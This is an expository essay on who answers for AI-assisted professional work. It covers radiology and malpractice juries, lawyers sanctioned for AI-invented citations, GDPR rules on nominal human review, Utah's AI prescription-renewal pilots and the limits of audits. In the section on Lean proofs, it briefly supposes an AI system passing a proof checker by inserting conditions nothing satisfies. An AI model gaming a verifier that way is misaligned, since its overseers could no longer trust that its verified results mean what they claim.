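Radiologists faced this kind of hindsight before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it. AI software marks abnormalities in advance, and some hospitals store those marks permanently with the image.

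Jurors don't see the software's false alarms. Suppose it flags 100 scans and only ten show a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses the other 90 spares those patients further tests, and nobody sues her. If she also dismisses one of the ten, the jury hears only about that scan, where the software was right and she was wrong. Telling jurors how often the AI errs should make her decision easier to understand, and in the team's earlier work it reduced the liability they assigned.

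A radiologist worried about lawsuits is safest ordering more tests whenever the software flags something. In this example, 90 patients would have tests they didn't need. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that this causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

The incentive to agree with the software is weaker when it finds nothing, because a radiologist who suspects a bleed can order a test and is unlikely to be sued if she is wrong. But mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists who agreed with the AI, so a clean result gives her some protection if she and the software both miss something, and slightly less reason to look hard.

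Some radiologists say they feel this pressure. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents (32.3%) worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Only four said they looked less thoroughly after a negative AI result, though others may do this without noticing or admitting it.

### Separating AI advice from standard care

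Experiments on cancer treatment give a better idea of how much the AI's advice matters, because they also varied whether the doctor followed standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each participant read about an ovarian cancer patient whose doctor consulted an AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. They then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

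Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023, and with German physicians in 2023 and 2024. Higher ratings mean participants found the decision more reasonable.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI advised | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
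| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice and gave a nonstandard dose. That doctor departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice, so rejecting the AI explains only part of the low rating. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of following the AI. Doing so raised Americans' ratings by 1.22 points in 2020 but only 0.42 points in 2023, whichever dose the doctor gave.

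The overall pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect of following the AI was only about a third as large. People may have become less impressed by AI as they used it more. The two studies also recruited and excluded participants differently, which could explain some of the fall.

In 2020 Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The effect in 2023 was smaller, which doesn't support that prediction so far. The incentive still favors accepting AI advice, and it could lead a doctor to accept advice she would otherwise question.

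Following the AI is fine if it is usually right, but becomes a problem when the doctor has information the software lacks. Also, every participant judged a case in which harm had already occurred. A doctor who rejects bad advice may prevent both the harm and the lawsuit, and Tobia and colleagues point out that this benefit can outweigh any protection from following the AI.

All these participants read short written scenarios, without hearing rival experts or deliberating with other jurors, so the results don't predict verdicts. The results still give doctors a reason to follow the Federation of State Medical Boards' advice to record why they departed from an AI recommendation.

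### Four lawyers removed from one case

Judges impose sanctions partly to deter other lawyers. Professional liability policies commonly exclude sanctions, so lawyers often have to pay them themselves. *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer and a Mississippi city, is unusual because both sides filed briefs citing invented cases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026) lists six of them. On each side, a lawyer from another state had drafted the filings with help from AI, and a Mississippi lawyer had signed as local counsel.

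| Lawyer | Role | What went wrong | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathleen Wilson | Drafted for Withers | Used an AI drafting tool and verified nothing | $2,500 |
| Shauncey Ridgeway | Local counsel for Withers | Discussed the drafts but did not check the citations | $1,000 |
| Kathryn Williams | Drafted for the city | Relied on an AI research tool not designed for Mississippi law | $3,500 |
| Mark McClinton | Local counsel for the city | Let Williams add his signature to filings he had not read | $1,000 |

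Judge Sharion Aycock found that all four had violated Rule 11. In June 2026 she removed them from the case and referred them to disciplinary bodies. She also barred Wilson and Williams from her court for two years, because they had drafted the filings and acted in bad faith. She considered the two local counsel careless but not dishonest. Neither knew the drafter had used AI. Still, it would be hard to call them crumple zones, because both could have opened the briefs and looked up the cases.

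The clients suffered as well. Aycock had already cancelled a trial set for March, and both clients then had 60 days to find new lawyers. She acknowledged the hardship but thought the misconduct was too serious to let the lawyers stay.

Neither drafter had checked her work, despite the threat of sanctions. Wilson told the court that she had not known AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. Williams could not plausibly have claimed this, because her firm's policy required lawyers to verify the tool's output and most of the training courses she took in 2025 had covered AI.

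Wilson apologised at a hearing on 20 January. In March she filed two more documents with invented authorities, this time in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her in April. Being caught and questioned by a judge evidently didn't change her habits. But she had not yet been penalised when she filed those documents, so her case doesn't show whether a fine or a two-year ban would have stopped her.

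### What the case counts can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. In June 2025 eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) counted 149 decisions in it. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a vendor that checked the page two days later. This increase alone doesn't show that sanctions are ineffective.

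Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. That person is often not a lawyer, so the total doesn't measure lawyers' behaviour. An earlier version of the database, with 912 cases, shows the 50 most recent decisions, dated 9 to 23 January 2026. In 28 of them, the person responsible was self-represented. Such people have no law licence to lose and may never hear about a lawyer being fined.

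Those 50 decisions also suggest that sanctions are often light. Another 21 involved lawyers (and one a prosecutor), but only two of the 21 entries show an order to pay money. Five list warnings, and some cases were unfinished. If most lawyers who are caught receive a warning or a referral, a rising count is weak evidence of whether heavier penalties would deter them.

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to study only lawyers, leaving out 160 cases in which people represented themselves. She examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025, which involved 129 firms and government offices. Half of these were solo practices, and another 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers.

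The great majority of American law firms are small, so small firms would account for most of the cases even if every firm were equally careful. They may also have fewer people to catch an error before filing. To compare the risks, we would need to know how many AI-assisted filings each type of firm submits.

Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, and one of them, William Panichi, appeared in four within 30 days. He may have filed some of those papers before any court penalised him. Lawyers who corrected their practice after one sanction would not appear in the cases a second time.

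The number of decisions depends on four things: how many filings lawyers submit, what share of them involve AI, how often those contain a hallucination, and how often a court detects it and writes about it. Multiplying the four gives the expected count. Here is an invented example in which lawyers become more careful and the count still rises:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
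| Share that involve AI | 10% | 40% |
| Share of those with a hallucination | 1% | 0.5% |
| Filings with a hallucination | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that courts detect and write about | 10% | 40% |
| Decisions in the database | 100 | 800 |

The count rises eightfold although the error rate in AI-assisted filings halves. The number of bad filings doubles, so the courts have more to deal with. Sanctions or better software might have caused the drop in the error rate.

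Detection has probably improved too, because judges and opposing lawyers now look for invented cases and have software that checks citations. Decisions also lag behind filings. The defective briefs in *Withers* dated from November 2025 and the sanctions from June 2026, so a penalty can have an effect well before the count reflects it. A falling count would be just as hard to interpret. Judges might stop writing about routine errors, or AI tools might invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, which is harder to detect.

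A better test would be to check the citations in a random sample of filings from many courts, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Researchers could then compare how the error rate changed after a well-publicised sanction in the court that imposed it and in similar courts that had not imposed one. If errors fell more in the court that imposed the sanction, that would be good evidence of deterrence, but researchers would also have to check whether lawyers there had simply stopped using AI.

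## When AI work is released without an individual signer

Some organisations release AI decisions that no individual has checked or signed, which leaves no signer for penalties to influence. Others put a person's name on decisions that person barely looked at. European data protection law gives people extra rights when a machine decides alone, so it has had to distinguish both practices from real human decisions.

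### Telling a human decision from a nominal one

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

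Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a company could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on everything. Guidelines that European regulators finalised in 2018 try to prevent this by requiring that the employee have the authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve a claim and presumably the competence, but they can't have considered much data in 1.2 seconds. A European insurer that worked this way would probably be making solely automated decisions, regardless of who signed the letters.

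Article 22 covers decisions about people, such as refusing a claim. It does not reach a bridge design or a mathematics paper.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender turned OQ down after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her her score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal the factors behind the score or their weights. It also said that its customers made the lending decisions.

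The German court that referred the case worried that nobody would then have to explain the refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the logic of the score, and the lender wouldn't have the information to explain it. The Court of Justice agreed that this would leave a gap. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR*, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

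A high rate of agreement, though, doesn't show whether a bank's staff follow the score without thinking or consider it and agree because it is usually right. The court didn't have to distinguish between these, and it is unclear how far its judgment applies to a draft that a professional reads and edits. Still, the judgment means a supplier can't always avoid answering by pointing to the customer who made the final decision. In an Austrian case in February 2025, the same court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh the claim.

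Britain has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of hospital software that sorts incoming patients by urgency. It treats this as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved. The definition of "meaningful" is still partly open. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for secondary legislation that defines it, and in a draft impact assessment the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

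The new British rules also permit more automated decision-making. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift, in effect since 5 February 2026, from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a framework that relies on safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. Privacy campaigners may dislike the change, but a company that may lawfully remove the human has less reason to keep someone who does nothing just to appear to comply.

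### When review makes the results worse

The case for removing the signer is that a reviewer can spoil correct work as well as fix errors. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *r* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Review reduces errors only if:

(1 − *a*)*r* > *aw*

If the AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer corrects 60% of its errors, review helps as long as the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 3.2% of the correct answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to 0.6%. As the AI improves, a reviewer who used to help can therefore start to do net harm, even if the reviewer's own accuracy stays the same.

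In the largest review of the evidence, published in 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most of today's systems existed. People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to outperform the stronger partner when that was the human and underperform it when that was the AI.

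Radiologists showed a similar pattern in a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Their readings improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both.

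In a 2025 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians to decide how to manage patients described in writing. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. They didn't measurably improve the model's answers or make them worse, whereas physicians in the team's earlier trial on diagnosis did make them worse. Physicians would probably have less room to improve on a newer model.

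All this evidence concerns tasks with an agreed answer and complete information. The physicians could not examine the patients, and the model had all the information they had. In practice, a doctor may be able to add something the written case leaves out, such as that the patient never takes her pills.

### What an average hides

Higher average accuracy can hide much worse results for an unusual group. Suppose 50 of 10,000 patients have a rare condition that the software's developers hardly considered. The software is right for 98% of the other patients but only 20% of these 50, while a doctor is right for 93% of both groups.

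| | Software | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 9,950 ordinary patients | 199 | 697 |
| Errors among 50 patients with the rare condition | 40 | 3 or 4 |
| All errors | 239 | 700 |

A hospital that looked only at total errors would choose the software, and that would be better for most patients. The best arrangement would send the 50 rare patients to the doctor and the rest to the software, reducing errors to about 203, but the rare patients would have to be identified first. If the software can recognise them, the hospital can add a rule that refers them to the doctor. If the software mistakes them for ordinary patients, only someone who reviews every case could notice, and that person would spend most days confirming correct answers.

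Accuracy also doesn't settle who explains a failure. A patient harmed by a wrong decision can ask a doctor what she noticed and why she discounted it. Her memory may be unreliable, as with the pilots who recalled cues they had never seen, but a board can question her and compare her account with the chart. An organisation that removes her needs another way for someone to ask questions, get an explanation and stop the system if the explanation is bad.

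### A company answers for its eye test

The oldest established example in medicine is IDx-DR, which tests for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first medical AI device allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The product is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker is now called Digital Diagnostics.

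A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software checks whether the images are good enough, then returns one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or test again in 12 months. The trial that supported its authorisation analysed 819 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, it would miss about 13 of them and send about 84 of the other 900 to a specialist.

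The company has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should do this because they are best placed to manage the risk. Holding the company liable makes sense here because it chose the training data and set the referral threshold, while a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph had no control over either. The doctor is still responsible for making sure the test is suitable for the patient and for following up the referral.

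The company can explain less than a specialist could. It can produce the image, the software version and the trial results, and check whether the system was performing normally, but it may not be able to say why the software missed the disease in a particular eye. The clinic can stop using the test at any time, and the FDA can act against the device everywhere. The narrow task helps a great deal because everyone knows in advance what the software may decide and what counts as a mistake.

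### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing the same idea on prescriptions. A state office created in 2024 can agree, together with the regulator of a profession, to suspend particular state rules for one company for a limited period. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, and the service started in January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, a renewal goes through these steps:

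1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle or an old label.
2. The software looks for a more recent prescription in a national database.
3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is working.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal of up to 90 days to the pharmacy. If not, it passes the case to a physician.

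The software can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list had 192 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

At least four other companies have similar agreements. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes the one with Legion Health. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) covers Nolla Health, whose app can issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels that were approved in advance. August AI's pilot for renewals and Expect Fitness's pilot for pelvic floor therapy had not begun by early October 2026.

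| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals for chronic conditions | Psychiatric renewals | First prescriptions for acne |
| Physician or other clinician reviews all cases before release | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Reviews all cases after release | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 cases | Next 500 patients |
| After that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Samples, plus audits after incidents | Weekly samples |

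The state has since tightened Doctronic's first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can advance. This is an improvement because 250 routine renewals of blood pressure pills would show little about antidepressants.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. At least one of the two thought renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. Physicians considered 31% of the software's refusals overly cautious. For 1,000 requests, these rates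 would mean 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither physician thought appropriate, and about 87 unnecessary referrals to a doctor.

The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. Legion's agreement with the regulator sets a threshold of more than 98% on its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Neither of Doctronic's figures, 91% and 97%, would meet that threshold, though 97% would come close.

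However, according to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation between doctors. The state has also started an independent evaluation.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. The lack of incidents is reassuring about the service as patients experienced it, but because physicians were still approving every renewal, it is little evidence of what would happen without them.

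### A name on the prescription

Utah's prescriptions do carry a physician's name. The office says in its FAQ that every prescription is issued under an overseeing physician's licence, "so there is an accountable practitioner behind every order", and that the licensing standards for these professionals have not changed.

The Doctronic agreement is hard to reconcile with this. Under section 15(D), the state's licensing division will not enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider whose only reliance on the AI is being the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. The waiver is fair to the physician, who in the later phases may never see the case. But it means the pharmacist has the name of someone to call, while the licensing division lacks its usual power over that person. If the physician has no part in the decision, printing the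 company's name would be more honest.

Patients keep the right to sue. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and their terms may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Doctronic says it has such insurance. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, points out in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company bears the responsibility a signing doctor would. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, also raised unresolved questions about accountability, according to TechRepublic.

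The company can explain more than the eye test's maker could, because the agreement requires it to log every decision point. A patient can find out which questions the software asked and what she answered, but the log may not capture the real reason for a renewal.

The state office and the company can each stop the pilot by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the medical board cannot. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme, and the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that physicians still reviewed every renewal, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*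 (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

Federal regulators could also intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's software may be a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA has so far signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewals, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

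### A machine checks the work

In mathematics, a program can check proofs. The author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whether it comes from an AI or a professor. A reader can also have Lean list the axioms a proof relies on, which shows whether the author added any axioms or left a step unproved.

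If the kernel works properly, the guarantee is that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Whether the formal statement means what its author says it means is a separate question, and two small examples show how it can go wrong:

- Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. A reader who thinks the symbols have their usual meaning would call that false.
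- Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square. There are no such numbers, so the claim is true but empty. An AI system asked to prove something difficult could succeed by slipping in conditions that nothing satisfies.

Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, as *Go Check Yourself* did for the paper signed by Claude. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, because a 20-line statement may have a 20,000-line proof. But the reader must be an expert, and the definitions can be long in advanced fields.

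Software is one place to test how useful formal proof is outside mathematics. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to several compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of it correct. The bugs found in CompCert were in parts the proofs didn't cover. The proofs worked extremely well for the parts they did cover, but users still needed to know which parts those were.

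The same limit would apply in engineering. A program could prove that a beam carries the load in the specification, but if that load is for an office and the building is a restaurant, the beam will be too weak even though the proof is valid. In law, software can confirm that a case exists and contains a quotation. Nobody has formally defined what it means for a case to support an argument, so a person still has to judge whether it does.

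The person who confirmed that a proof's statement was the right one to prove can answer questions about that choice. Anyone can inspect the proof itself, though reading thousands of verified steps may not help them understand why the result is true. A journal or software team can also refuse to release anything the proof checker rejects, but this won't block a valid proof of the wrong statement.

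### An institution samples the output

The third substitute is to release the work and check a sample of it. American laboratories have done something similar with cervical smears for decades. Technologists may report a negative smear without a pathologist signing it, but federal rules require a senior person to re-examine at least 10% of the negatives, including some from high-risk patients. The laboratory must re-examine the selected smears before it reports their results. The rules also limit each technologist to 100 slides in 24 hours.

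An audit like this can measure how often the work is wrong if the auditor picks the sample at random and judges the work independently. The number of cases reviewed matters more than the percentage. A company that reviews 5% of 20,000 renewals (1,000 cases) learns much more than one that reviews 10% of 200 (20 cases). If an auditor checks *n* random cases and finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 1.2% after 250 cases without an error and 0.24% after 1,250.

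Sampling is much weaker at protecting individual patients. If Doctronic reached its last phase and issued 1,000 renewals a month, ten of them harmful, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them about 35% of the time. Even if the auditor recognised every harmful renewal in a 10% sample, the first one caught would on average be the tenth one issued, and the patients before it would already have collected their pills.

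The share of work that is reviewed can also change without much notice. The signed agreement with Doctronic requires physicians to review every renewal after it is released in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare describes that phase as a check of 10% of cases. If that description is right, the second phase would provide about a tenth of the evidence planned in the agreement before the move to lighter checks.

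An auditor does better by checking more of the cases where errors are likely or serious, such as newly added drugs and patients who take many medicines, while keeping a random sample of everything else. The random sample might reveal the rare patients whom the software mistakes for ordinary ones. If they make up one in 200, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 60% of the time, so it can take months to see a pattern.

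An auditor can answer questions about error rates, and about a particular case if it was in the sample and the logs survive. For any other case, the institution can later reconstruct what happened but can't claim anyone checked it. The contract determines whether the auditor can stop the system. Utah's law requires the state office to audit each company while its agreement is in force, and the office can end the agreement based on what it finds. A hospital's own audit team may only be able to report to the manager who bought the software.
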